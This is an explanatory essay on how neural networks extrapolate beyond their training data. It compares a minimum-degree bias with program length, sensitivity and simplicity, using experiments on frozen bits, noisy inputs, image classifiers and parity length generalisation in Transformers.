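Abbe and colleagues analyse this for networks that compute only linear functions. When all the weights start close to zero, the offset in the last layer changes quickly because it feeds straight into the output. The weight on the frozen bit changes slowly at first because its effect passes through other weights that are still tiny. By the time those weights have grown, the last offset already supplies nearly all of the constant. The leakage therefore shrinks towards zero as the starting weights get smaller. The researchers prove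 this for networks in which each input has its own chain of weights and, under a condition on the starting weights, for two-layer networks with full connections. They conjecture the same for deeper networks, and a four-layer experiment supports this.

If the constant value is 0, the frozen bit's first-layer weights always multiply zero, so the training data provide no information about them. These weights keep their random starting values unless something else changes them. Common training methods penalise large weights, which shrinks these weights towards zero, so a later change in the bit has little effect.

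In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues compared ordinary training with a method that averages the predictions of many networks, weighted by a prior and by their fit to the data. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with the value 0. Ordinary training brings the weights on these pixels close to zero. The averaging method draws them at random from the prior, because the training data don't constrain them. If noise later brightens a corner pixel, the random weights disturb the output. On foggy or brightened digits, one version of the averaging method did no better than random guessing, while a group of ten ordinarily trained networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

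The same problem arises when the inputs satisfy any fixed linear relation during training, such as two sensors that always agree. Averaging scored over five points higher than a single ordinarily trained network on clean images, but on heavily pixelated colour photographs it scored 44% and the single network scored 69%.

The prior was at fault in these experiments because it treated corner pixels as no less likely to matter than central ones, which is implausible for images of digits. Izmailov and colleagues improved the results with a prior that keeps first-layer weights small for directions in which the training inputs never vary. That prior is sensible when noise appears in corners that were black during training, but it would be wrong for the bakery's oven.

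### Twenty inputs joined by AND

The Transformer trained on the AND of twenty inputs did not ignore the five that were always true in training. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* argues that this happened because the RASP-L program that searches the whole list for a false input is short.

A RASP-L program takes a list and returns a list of the same length. It has no loops or branches. Some operations apply the same function to every item in the list. Others work like attention. For each position, they check that position and all earlier ones, select those that pass a yes-or-no test, and combine their values. A Transformer can implement each line of the program in at most one layer.

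The L in RASP-L stands for "learnable". The older language RASP also allows operations that a Transformer could perform but is unlikely to learn from examples. RASP-L limits numbers to small integers and restricts what programs can do with positions. A program can check which of two positions comes first and move one step forwards or backwards, but it cannot calculate where the middle of a list is.

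Searching for a false input needs only one attention-like operation, so it can be written in one line. The proposed general rule is that Transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data.

The AND result is a narrower exception to the minimum-degree bias than it may seem. Training used only sixteen different inputs, one with every bit true and fifteen with a single false bit among the first fifteen. The minimum-degree interpolator for these is "1 minus the number of false bits among the first fifteen", which has degree 1. But "1 minus the number of false bits among all twenty" also fits them with degree 1, and it gives the right answer on every test input. The test therefore shows only that the Transformer kept degree-1 terms for the five frozen bits where a constant would have fit the training data, not that it learned any high-degree term.

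There is a good reason to keep them. The Gaussian calculation treats the coefficients as independent, so evidence that fifteen inputs matter does not make it more likely that the other five do. But if a chain of twenty links fails when any of the first fifteen breaks, most people would expect it to fail when any of the last five breaks too, even if none of those ever has. A prior can express this expectation by making similar inputs likely to have similar coefficients.

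Something like this is built into Transformers, which process every position with the same weights. An ordinary multi-layer network has separate weights for each input, and *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* notes that the AND result does not hold for such networks. It also suggests that applying the same program to every digit may explain a result by Lee and colleagues, who trained a Transformer on three-digit additions in which no number began with 5, although 5 appeared in other places. The Transformer still did surprisingly well on numbers beginning with 5.

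### How leakage varies with irrelevant inputs

Abbe and colleagues replied that the AND experiment is a boundary case, based on measurements with added irrelevant inputs. Their test with a frozen bit used the product x1x2x3x4 with x1 always +1 during training, so the minimum-degree interpolator is x2x3x4. Leakage here is the coefficient that the trained network gives to the full product. With no irrelevant inputs, the Transformer recovered almost the whole product, so the leakage was close to 1. With a few irrelevant inputs added, the leakage fell rapidly and the network learned the minimum-degree interpolator.

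If the variances fall or stay equal as the degree rises, the Gaussian calculation gives the higher-degree term a share of at most one half, so it cannot explain leakage near 1. Some other preference must be at work in the four-input case. Program length does not clearly explain the leakage either. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) points out that RASP-L has no short program for the product of all inputs, although the paper's own theory predicts that some ordinary Transformers can learn that product. With only four inputs, however, a network could count how many are −1 and learn the answer for each count. This shortcut would not work with irrelevant inputs, because the count would include them.

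The same consideration weakens the reply as an argument for degree over program length. If the AND problem included irrelevant inputs, a program that searched the whole list for a 0 would no longer fit the training data. A program that did fit would have to specify which positions count, and including the five frozen ones would no longer save any steps. Degree and program length are therefore both compatible with a change in behaviour when irrelevant inputs appear. Abbe and colleagues' measurements used products, so they do not show what a Transformer would do with AND in that situation.

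Real problems usually contain many irrelevant inputs, so the reply matters in practice. But the effect of extra inputs depends on the network. Abbe and colleagues repeated the two-input product experiment, with the combination (−1, −1) missing, after raising the total number of inputs from 15 to 40. Leakage fell in the random-feature model, as theory predicts, but stayed about the same in the Transformer, the multi-layer network and the two-layer network with differently scaled weights. In the multi-layer network, larger training steps increased the leakage, but it stayed below one half at every step size they tried.

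### One-way attention

The Transformers in most of Abbe and colleagues' experiments can use information from every position. Language models normally use causal attention, which limits each position to itself and earlier ones. The AND experiment also used causal attention.

Abbe and colleagues tested causal attention on products of two of sixteen inputs, with one of the two frozen at +1. Some of their networks had position embeddings, which are learned numbers that mark each input's place in the sequence. The table shows average leakage over ten runs, with inputs numbered 1 to 16.

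| Inputs multiplied | Frozen input | Leakage without position embeddings | Leakage with position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 15 and 16 | 15 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 15 and 16 | 16 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3 and 9 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 3 and 9 | 9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 and 14 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 and 14 | 14 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Most of the values are close to zero, so the minimum-degree interpolator usually describes these networks well. In the two large exceptions, 0.55 and 0.47, the frozen input was at the very beginning or the very end of the sequence. When leakage is near one half, the terms with and without the frozen input almost cancel after that input flips. At 0.55, the network outputs about −0.1 times the other input, while the minimum-degree interpolator would output the other input and the target is the negative of that input.

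With position embeddings, only one placement had noticeable leakage. The Transformer in the AND experiment had learned position embeddings, so causal attention alone is unlikely to account for its result. Because leakage also differed greatly between placements, predicting what a causal Transformer will do with a frozen bit requires knowing where the bit sits in the sequence and how the network represents position, as well as the degree of the target.

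### Tests of degree and program length since 2024

Most recent tests of program length use short sequences for training and longer ones for testing, rather than holding an input fixed during training. Degree is awkward to apply there because the number of inputs changes, whereas one program can handle sequences of any length.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) replaces RASP-L with C-RASP, a more precisely defined language based on counting the positions that meet a condition. It proves that an idealised learner will generalise to longer sequences on any function that has a C-RASP program. In its experiments, Transformers succeeded on the simple languages that had a C-RASP program and failed on the others. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive account of length generalisation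 its authors know of.

Evidence from inside trained networks also supports the explanation of the AND result. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) tried to extract programs from small Transformers trained on artificial tasks. The Transformers that handled longer sequences often implemented simple RASP programs, which suggests that short programs describe how some networks compute as well as what they output.

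However, knowing that a program exists does not tell us how much training is enough. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) studies a counterpart of the minimum-degree interpolator, an ideal learner that always picks the least complex C-RASP function that fits the data. For the simplest class of programs, with numbers of precision up to T, seeing all strings up to a length of order T² is enough. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) shows that no algorithm can compute the required length for C-RASP as a whole. For a restricted version of the language, the length can grow exponentially. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* adds that a short program may still be hard to learn, because a large network with random starting weights mixes many computations.

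Degree is also a poor predictor of which functions Transformers can learn from long inputs. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* compares the function that outputs the first input, which has degree 1, with the majority of all inputs, whose degree equals the number of inputs when that number is odd. The paper proves that, for long enough inputs, a Transformer with random weights almost never computes the degree-1 function, but its experiments show that Transformers learn majority reliably. It proposes sensitivity as the explanation. Flipping the first input always changes the output of the degree-1 function, whereas for most combinations of inputs no single flip changes the majority.

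These studies support program length or sensitivity as the better measure for long sequences, while Abbe and colleagues' measurements support degree for a fixed number of inputs, most of them irrelevant. A more direct comparison would combine many irrelevant inputs with a short program that uses the frozen inputs. For example, relevant inputs could appear as the letters A and B, and irrelevant ones as C and D. The target would be "false" if any B occurs, and five of the A/B inputs would always be A in training. The short program looks for a B anywhere, while the minimum-degree interpolator ignores those five places, so the trained network's answer when the only B is in one of them would show which measure predicts it better.

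## Inputs read with random errors: the case for low degree

So far the learner has always received the true inputs, but in practice sensors fail and clerks tick the wrong box. Such errors are the best general argument for low degree, because they distort a product of many inputs far more than a single input.

### How much to trust a term of each degree

Suppose the true inputs are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and an instrument misreads each one independently with probability e. The label depends on the true inputs, but the learner sees only the readings. An input read as +1 is truly +1 with probability 1 − e and −1 with probability e, so its expected value is 1 − 2e. By independence, the expected product of k inputs is (1 − 2e)^k times the product of their readings. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is therefore the target polynomial with every degree-k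 term multiplied by (1 − 2e)^k.

For e = 0.1, the factors are:

| Degree of the term | Factor | Chance that the product of the readings is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 82% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 55% |

The product of the readings is correct when the number of misreadings is even. With ten inputs, that is only slightly more likely than not.

This preference is much milder than the one in the degree-profile. With an error rate of 10%, each extra degree shrinks a term by only another fifth. If the squared weights of real functions fell at the matching rate, by a factor of 0.64 per degree, the formula for frozen bits would give the higher-degree term 39% of the total, while the minimum-degree interpolator gives it none.

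### Stability and the number of examples

Low degree also limits how often small input errors change the output. A function's average sensitivity is the average number of inputs that would change the output if flipped alone. For a function with ±1 outputs, it equals the sum of each term's degree times its squared coefficient. The squared coefficients add up to 1, so the average sensitivity is at most the degree. If each input is misread independently with probability e, the output changes with probability at most e times the average sensitivity.

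With e = 0.1, this limit is 15% for the majority of three votes, and the exact figure is 13.6%. The product of ten inputs changes 45% of the time. A very stable function can still have high degree. The AND of ten inputs has degree 10, but flipping one input changes the output only if the other nine are all true, so its average sensitivity is about 0.02.

Low-degree functions also take fewer examples to learn. With 100 inputs, a polynomial has 101 possible terms if its degree is at most 1, 5,051 if it is at most 2, and 166,751 if it is at most 3. A learner that has to determine every coefficient separately needs at least as many examples as there are terms. Misreadings increase the number of examples needed. With e = 0.1, a degree-10 term appears in the data at only 0.11 times its true size, and detecting it takes about 87 times as many examples as it would with accurate readings.

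The number of possible terms matters less if the target has only a few of them. Zhang and colleagues point out that when the coefficients have a limited total size, the number of examples required by standard guarantees grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible terms. Going from degree 3 to degree 10 would multiply the required examples by about two and a half, although finding the right terms could still take an impractical amount of computation.

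### When an unseen input is a mistake

These arguments assume that every input can occur in training. We can extend them to an unseen region by asking why an unseen input would appear. One possibility is that the true input is still in the seen region and the instrument recorded it incorrectly. The best prediction is then an average over the true inputs that could have produced the reading. The table applies this to four earlier examples, with e = 0.1 and all true inputs in the seen region equally common.

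| Example | Unseen reading | Best prediction | Minimum-degree interpolator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sensors that always agree | They disagree | 0 | 0 |
| Oven always on | "Off" | Same as "on" | Same as "on" |
| Product of two inputs, never both −1 | Both −1 | −0.89 | −3, or −1 after rounding |
| Majority, voters 1 and 2 never both against | Both against | Sides with voter 3 | Sides with voter 3 after rounding |

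In the third example, at least one of the two readings must be wrong. Exactly one misreading is 18 times as likely as two. If only one reading is wrong, the true inputs differed, so the label is −1. Applying the intended function x1x2 to the readings would give +1, which is wrong about 95% of the time.

This is a strong defence of the minimum-degree interpolator, but the match does not hold for every target. Suppose the target is x2, and again the two inputs are never both −1. If both are read as −1, the error is about equally likely to be in either input, so the best prediction is close to 0. The minimum-degree interpolator outputs −1 instead.

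The defence also fails when the reading is accurate and the world has changed. If someone really does switch off the oven, the loaf stays cold. For the product of two inputs with an error rate of 10%, −1 remains the better guess until the missing combination makes up about 6.5% of true cases. With an error rate of 1%, the threshold is about 0.7%, so a learner should take a strange reading more seriously when the instrument is more reliable.

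### Transformers trained on misread inputs

In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied what Transformers learn from inputs with this kind of noise. They generated random strings of bits, computed each label from the clean string, and then flipped each bit with a fixed probability. They trained the networks on the noisy strings and tested them on clean ones. For comparison, they calculated the best rule for noisy strings, which is the sign of the polynomial with its terms shrunk as above.

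Transformers did well on some targets. In one set of experiments, the target was the majority of three or five bits hidden among 20 to 50, with 2,000 training examples. At modest noise levels, the median of 300 Transformers came close to the best possible accuracy and beat the best of 300 LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a sequence one item at a time. Transformers also learned the product of four bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs did.

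For both kinds of target, the best rule for noisy strings is the clean target. A product has only one term, and noise shrinks that term without changing its sign. Noise is therefore no reason to replace a product with a lower-degree function when the task is to choose a label.

Most functions have several terms of different degrees, and shrinking them unequally can change the answer. Suppose four people vote and a tie counts as a pass. If the instrument misreads 32% of the votes and the readings show one vote in favour, there is a 54% chance that the motion actually passed. The best rule for noisy readings is therefore to answer "pass" unless all four votes read as against. On accurate readings, this rule is wrong for four of the sixteen combinations. When this target was hidden among 30 bits, none of Peters and colleagues' networks came close to learning the clean function.

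They also generated 3,200 random functions that each depended on a few of ten bits, with input error rates of up to 30%. Transformers reached nearly the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but usually failed to learn the clean target. The failures were worse when the best rule for noisy strings was much less sensitive than the target. That simpler rule also tended to fit the noisy data better, so the results do not yet show that a preference for simplicity caused the failures.

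To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked for a target that fits the noisy data almost as well as the best rule does. They chose a function that outputs 1 when exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are 1, with an error rate of 20%. The noise formula gives a best rule that also outputs 1 when two of the bits read as 1. This rule is less sensitive than the target and less than half a percentage point more accurate on noisy strings, but it is wrong on 11% of clean ones. Transformers moved towards it. When the researchers added a reward for sensitivity to the training objective, some networks learned the clean target, but only within a narrow range of reward strengths. Someone with only noisy data would struggle to find that range, since the two rules are almost equally accurate on such data.

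Whether this counts as a failure depends on the inputs the network will receive. The Transformers learned nearly the best available rule for readings from the same unreliable instrument, but it is the wrong function for readings from a better one. Every clean string can also occur as a noisy one, so the network is not extrapolating to an unseen region. At error rates below about 10%, the best rule for these small random functions was usually the clean target, and Peters and colleagues acknowledge that natural datasets may not be noisy enough for the two to differ.

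### Weakening the preference for simple functions

To test whether a preference for simplicity is still useful without noise, Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied its strength in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They used networks with seven binary inputs, which allow 128 input combinations. To measure a network's prior, they set its weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how well its list of 128 outputs could be compressed, a measure closer to description length than to degree.

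The number of possible functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. With small random weights, the probability of each function roughly halved with each bit, so the networks were about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. With weights eight times as large, the bias toward simple functions was weaker. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions are so numerous that the networks almost always produced one.

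Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the input combinations and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker preference made many more errors on simple targets, and both kinds did poorly on very complex ones. A learner that chose at random among all functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. Larger initial weights also led to more errors on handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

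This is good evidence that some preference for simplicity is necessary. However, the 64 test combinations were held out at random, so the experiment does not cover cases where training systematically leaves something out.

The main mathematical guarantee has the same limit. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains it with a prior P(h) over functions h. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new data is at most

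training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a function with prior probability 2^(−100) has an error rate at most 6 percentage points above its training error. For a function with prior probability 2^(−1000), the margin is 19 points. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that the new data come from the same source. It also works for any prior, including one that favours high degree, so it cannot show that simple functions are more likely to be true.

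Wilson recommends a soft preference for simpler functions, which penalises complex functions but does not rule them out. In one demonstration, he fitted curves with polynomials of degree 2, of degree 15, and of degree 15 with a penalty that grew with the power of each term. The penalised polynomials did as well as the others or better on all three test problems and with every amount of data. If such a penalty grows ever more steeply, the fit approaches the minimum-degree interpolator, which reflects a much stricter preference than the one he defends.

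The best strength also varies between tasks, even when the test data resemble the training data. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tuned the curves inside simpler networks, much as they later did with Transformers. For image classification, the best curves closely resembled standard ones and improved accuracy very little. On sixteen tabular datasets, networks with standard curves were often less accurate than decision trees, and adjusted curves closed the gap by allowing more abrupt changes in the output. On 22 small arithmetic and algebra tasks, a single curve tuned on all of them raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%.

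### Measuring and reducing the degree of image classifiers

Images have too many inputs to write out a classifier's polynomial. Zhang and colleagues gradually blend one image into another and fit a polynomial in one variable to the network's output along the way. To get the effective degree, they multiply the size of each coefficient by the degree of its term, add up the results and average over many pairs of images.

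The correlation they found between effective degree and the gap between training and test accuracy could come from a third factor that affects both, so they also added effective degree to the training objective as a penalty. This raised test accuracy on small colour photographs from 87.8% to 90.8%. The gain disappeared when they computed the penalty from random pixels instead of real images. The benefit apparently comes from a low degree near real data, and a penalty applied there does not necessarily control how the network behaves far away.

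They then tested the penalty on inputs that differed from the training data. They further trained CLIP, a model already trained on captioned images, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The test sets included sketches, artistic renderings and objects in unusual positions. For the larger of two models, the penalty raised average accuracy on five such sets from 53.7% to 55.3%, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 81.4% to 82.2%. The gain on shifted data was about twice as large, which is modest evidence that lower degree helps beyond the training distribution. However, CLIP's earlier training had probably included many similar pictures, so these inputs were not strictly unseen.

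In another test, lower degree did not help. Each image combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or truck, and in training either half alone determined the label. With or without the penalty, networks scored over 99.8% on similar test images. When the researchers randomised the digits and left the photographs informative, accuracy fell to about 48%. The penalty did not push the networks towards the photographs, because the digits were simpler and fitted the data perfectly.

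### Evidence from shifts in natural data

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, made CLIP models simpler by smoothing the curves in their hidden units. They measured simplicity by how strongly a model responds to gradual changes across an image compared with fine detail. After further training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one smoothed model improved from 96.0% to 96.7% on the original test set, and from 90.2% to 92.3% and 86.0% to 87.2% on two newly collected test sets.

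The results were less clear for wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations. With the same moderate smoothing, one model's score fell from 27.4 to 27.0 and another's rose from 27.5 to 30.9. The researchers adjusted simplicity differently for a third model, which had a different architecture. It scored 24.7 without adjustment and about 26.6 after a change in either direction. Chang and colleagues report that greater simplicity improved performance, but they averaged scores from familiar and new locations, and much of the gain came from the familiar ones.

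Simplicity made the models more vulnerable to deliberate attacks. As one model's curves became smoother, its accuracy fell from 41% to 27% on images that an attacker had altered slightly to cause mistakes. The stability argument for low degree assumes random errors, so it doesn't cover errors that an attacker chooses.

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, provide evidence against a preference for simplicity under other kinds of shift. They compared ordinary gradient descent with Adam, a training method that rescales each weight's adjustments. On an artificial problem, they proved that gradient descent learns a straight boundary between two classes, while a simplified version of Adam learns a bent one closer to the best possible. They then used four standard datasets in which a misleading feature usually accompanies the right answer, such as water behind water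 birds. Adam had higher accuracy on the group of examples where the model did worst. This is indirect evidence about simplicity, since the two methods also differ in other ways. The difficult groups also appear in training, though rarely, so the training data contain some evidence against the misleading feature.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain why the results conflict. They treat a network as if it minimised total description length, and predict when it will switch from a simple rule to a more complex one. If the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per training example, it becomes the better choice after 10,000 examples. They tested this on networks trained to tell small digits from large ones in handwritten images with added colours and watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points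 had a correlation of 0.976.

In one version, colour was a simple but unreliable clue, and networks switched to the digit's shape only once they had enough data. In the other, the unreliable clue was a set of watermarks that a network would have to memorise, and networks relied on shape until they had so much data that memorising the watermarks became worthwhile. A preference for simplicity therefore helped when the reliable feature was simpler than the misleading one, and hurt otherwise.

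A learner switches to a more complex rule only if that rule predicts some training examples better. Two interpolators predict every training example equally well, so by Marty and colleagues' formula the simplest interpolator remains the best choice however much data of the same kind the learner receives, even if it is wrong about the unseen region.

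## Parity on inputs beyond the training range

Parity shows what happens when new data also enlarge the seen region. The parity of k inputs is their product, x1x2…xk. It is +1 if an even number of the inputs are −1, and −1 if an odd number are. A corridor lamp with a switch at every door works this way, since flipping any one switch changes whether the lamp is on.

Suppose training covers only inputs with at most r entries equal to −1. In the lamp example, no more than r switches have ever been away from their starting positions at once. Researchers treat extrapolation to inputs with more −1s as a form of length generalisation, because entries of +1 leave a product unchanged, so the number of −1s acts as the length of the problem.

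### Three inputs, with at most one −1

With three inputs and r = 1, the seen region contains (+1, +1, +1), where parity is +1, and the three inputs with a single −1, where parity is −1. At least one of any two inputs is +1, so x1x2 = x1 + x2 − 1, as in the two-input problem, and the same holds for the other pairs. Substituting these equations into x1x2x3 gives the minimum-degree interpolator:

x1 + x2 + x3 − 2.

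This function equals 1 when no coordinate is −1 and falls by 2 for each coordinate that is. It outputs −3 instead of +1 when two coordinates are −1, and −5 instead of −1 when all three are. It is therefore off by 4 on each of the four unseen inputs, which makes its mean squared error over all eight inputs 8.

Raising r to 2 adds three training examples and leaves only (−1, −1, −1) unseen. The new interpolator outputs 7 there, while parity is still −1. The mean squared error is again 8.

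### The error for longer inputs

The same substitution works for any r. Among any r + 1 inputs at least one is +1, so the product of their (x − 1) factors is zero, and terms of degree r or less can replace every product of r + 1 inputs. For parity, the resulting polynomial depends only on s, the number of −1s:

1 − 2s + 4(s choose 2) − … + (−2)^r (s choose r).

Here (s choose i) is the number of ways to pick i things out of s. The table shows the outputs for five inputs.

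| Function | s = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Interpolator, r = 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −5 | −7 | −9 | 22 |
| Interpolator, r = 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 7 | 17 | 31 | 92 |
| Interpolator, r = 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −15 | −49 | 112 |
| Interpolator, r = 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 31 | 32 |

Abbe and colleagues prove that the mean squared error exceeds (k − 1 choose r)² when r is smaller than k. The interpolator has a constant term of magnitude (k − 1 choose r), parity has none, and the squared difference in each coefficient adds to the error. For fifteen inputs (k = 15) and r = 6, the error exceeds nine million.

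Rounding the interpolator's outputs to ±1 removes the huge numbers but does not correct the wrong labels. As a function of s, the interpolator is a polynomial of degree r, so it can cross zero at most r times. It already crosses r times between s = 0 and s = r to match the alternating labels, so it never changes sign again, and every input with more than r entries of −1 gets the same label. On these unseen inputs, wrong labels outnumber right ones by (k − 1 choose r). For inputs with k = 15 entries, the rounded interpolator is right on 43% of unseen inputs at r = 6 and 24% at r = 10.

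Even an unsystematic gap in the training data can cause a large error. If training covers all 32,768 combinations of fifteen inputs except one, the minimum-degree interpolator's output on the missing combination has magnitude 32,767 and the wrong sign. This is true whichever combination is missing, because cancelling the degree-15 term always requires changing the output there by 32,768.

Real networks are less extreme. In an experiment by Abbe and colleagues, an ordinary multi-layer network learned the parity of all fifteen inputs with r set to 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10, and then with no limit. As r decreased, the coefficient of the full product shrank and the network put more weight on low-degree terms, which is the direction the minimum-degree bias predicts. The experiment did not include a Transformer, and multi-layer networks had shown considerable leakage in other tests. The proof for random-feature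 models does not apply because this parity uses every input.

### What the learner gains from each added count

With fifteen input variables, the seen region contains 16 inputs at r = 1, 121 at r = 2 and 576 at r = 3. In each case, the number of possible terms of degree at most r is the same as the number of inputs. Therefore, for any set of labels on the seen region, even random ones, exactly one polynomial of degree at most r fits them. Its fit is no evidence that it will be right elsewhere. When r increases by one, the learner can fit the new labels by using terms of one higher degree, and it never continues the alternation beyond the seen region.

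A preference for short descriptions works differently on the same data. The rule "start at +1 and change sign for every −1" has a fixed length, regardless of the number of labels. If it takes 50 bits in some language, it is longer than a list of 16 labels, which takes 16 bits, but much shorter than a list of 576 labels.

Besides a list of labels, parity competes with rules that alternate up to t entries of −1 and then repeat the last label forever. If stating t adds 2 log₂ t bits to the parity program, a prior that halves a rule's weight for each extra bit gives such a rule 1/t² of parity's weight. Training on inputs with up to r entries of −1 eliminates every rule with t below r. The remaining rules together have about 0.39 times parity's weight at r = 3 and about 0.11 times at r = 10, so parity's relative weight grows even though its description stays the same.

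At r = 1, parity has no such advantage. The rule with t = 1, which outputs +1 only if all entries are +1, is no more complex than parity in this scheme. With fifteen inputs, it needs 14 two-input AND and OR gates, whereas the usual parity circuit needs 42. The rounded minimum-degree interpolator at r = 1 is this same rule. Someone who has seen a lamp go out whenever a single switch is flipped could reasonably conclude that the switches are wired in series, so that all of them must be closed. If the lamp stays on when two switches are flipped, that explanation is ruled out, but "off only when exactly one switch is flipped" still fits and is about as short to describe as parity. Ruling that out requires observations with three flipped switches.

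### Why parity is the clearest case for a flaw

In the earlier problems with a missing combination or a frozen bit, no data from the seen region could show which way of extrapolating was better. With parity, the learner can test a way of extrapolating by setting aside the training inputs with the most −1s, extrapolating to them from the others, and comparing the result with the known labels.

Minimum-degree extrapolation fails this test every time. From r = 1 it predicts −3 for the next count, where the label is +1. From r = 2 it predicts 7 instead of −1, and from r = 3 it predicts −15 instead of +1. The error doubles at each step, and the sign is always wrong. The parity program gets every held-out label right. A learner with data up to r = 10 can therefore see that the parity program has consistently extrapolated better, without knowing what the designer intended.

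Anyone who still trusts the minimum-degree interpolator must believe that the alternation stops exactly where the training data stop. This is logically possible, but the prior implies such a stop at every value of r and has been wrong each time so far.

The argument requires accurate inputs, because a 10% error rate makes the product of fifteen readings almost useless. It also requires enough counts to reveal a pattern, which r = 1 does not provide.

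The same bias can be useful if training eventually covers the whole range. Abbe and colleagues propose a "Degree-Curriculum", in which a network first trains on examples with few −1s and moves on to examples with more once its training error is small. Each stage requires only terms of slightly higher degree than the one before. A multi-layer network learned the parity of thirty inputs this way, but without the curriculum it failed even with 100,000 examples. The curriculum speeds up learning by supplying the larger counts during training, so the network does not have to extrapolate to them.

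### From few variables to many

Inputs can also get longer by gaining new variables. Suppose a network learns the parity of five inputs, but the last two are frozen at +1 in training. The minimum-degree interpolator ignores them and outputs x1x2x3. This is right whenever x4 and x5 agree, which is half of all inputs, so the mean squared error is 2. Ignoring the new variables is a milder fault here than extending a polynomial in s.

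Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, prove a no-free-lunch theorem for this situation. Any two rules that agree on the low-dimensional training inputs make equally many errors on the full space, averaged over every function that fits those inputs. Like the earlier ties, this result applies when answers are scored as right or wrong. In their example of addition, a learner cannot tell from sums of three-digit numbers what a fourth digit contributes, unless it assumes that every digit follows the same process.

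Like the general no-free-lunch results, the theorem shows that some assumption is necessary, but it does not make "each new digit works like the earlier ones" and "new digits do nothing" equally justified. The seen digits all work alike, which supports the first assumption, just as the held-out counts support parity.

Chen and colleagues point to earlier work on arithmetic by Jelassi and colleagues, in which including a tiny fraction of long sequences in the training data greatly improved length generalisation. Their explanation is that a network trained only on three-digit sums may ignore later digits, while a handful of five-digit sums forces it to process them. For parity, a learner that prefers short programs would benefit from such examples, because a few long inputs that continue the alternation eliminate all the rules that stop alternating earlier. A strict minimum-degree learner would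 gain much less, because it gets the sign wrong on a missing combination even when that is the only one missing from the training data.

Which functions count as low degree also depends on the network. Chen and colleagues prove that training leads several simplified architectures to the minimum-degree interpolator, but each architecture has its own building blocks for measuring degree. Each network succeeds only on targets that are simple in those building blocks. One of these architectures, a form of attention that uses only positions, extrapolates differently depending on whether it represents absolute positions or the distances between them.

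### Why a Transformer struggles in one pass

The natural way to compute parity is to go through the inputs one at a time and keep track of the parity so far. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions at once, so a single pass has too few sequential steps to do this directly when there are more inputs than layers.

The parallel alternative is to add up the entries and check whether the total is odd. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* argues that this generalises badly because the calculation becomes numerically unstable for large totals, and because there is no reason to expect a network that has learned to handle totals up to 30 to handle 50 correctly.

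Lintilhac describes a Transformer that computes parity by averaging the relevant bits, written as 0 and 1, in its attention layer. A small network then converts the average into an answer. With ten bits, averages of 0.4 and 0.5 must give opposite answers, and with a hundred bits, 0.49 and 0.50 must. The network's output therefore has to rise and fall more often and more steeply as the number of bits grows, so small changes in the weights cause larger errors. In experiments with small Transformers trained on 8,192 examples, products of five bits were the largest for which training converged, and they took many times longer to learn than smaller products.

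*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* trained Transformers to output parity in one pass, and they did no better than chance on inputs five or more symbols longer than those in training. Parity has no short program in RASP-L, so the failure fits both the shortest-program hypothesis and the minimum-degree bias and does not distinguish between them. It also shows that a preference for short descriptions favors parity only in a language that can express loops concisely, which a Transformer limited to one pass cannot do.

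### Writing down the running parity

A Transformer that produces text can get around the limit on steps by writing intermediate results and reading them back. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, each input bit came with a letter marking its position. Before answering, the network had to write the letter of each 1 in turn, followed by a plus or minus sign for the parity so far. For the bits 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, labelled a to e, the correct output is "+ c − d +", and the last sign is the answer.

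Some networks trained on inputs of up to 30 bits had perfect accuracy on 50-bit inputs, and all of those trained on up to 40 bits did. The paper describes this as the first strong length generalisation on parity by Transformers trained from scratch.

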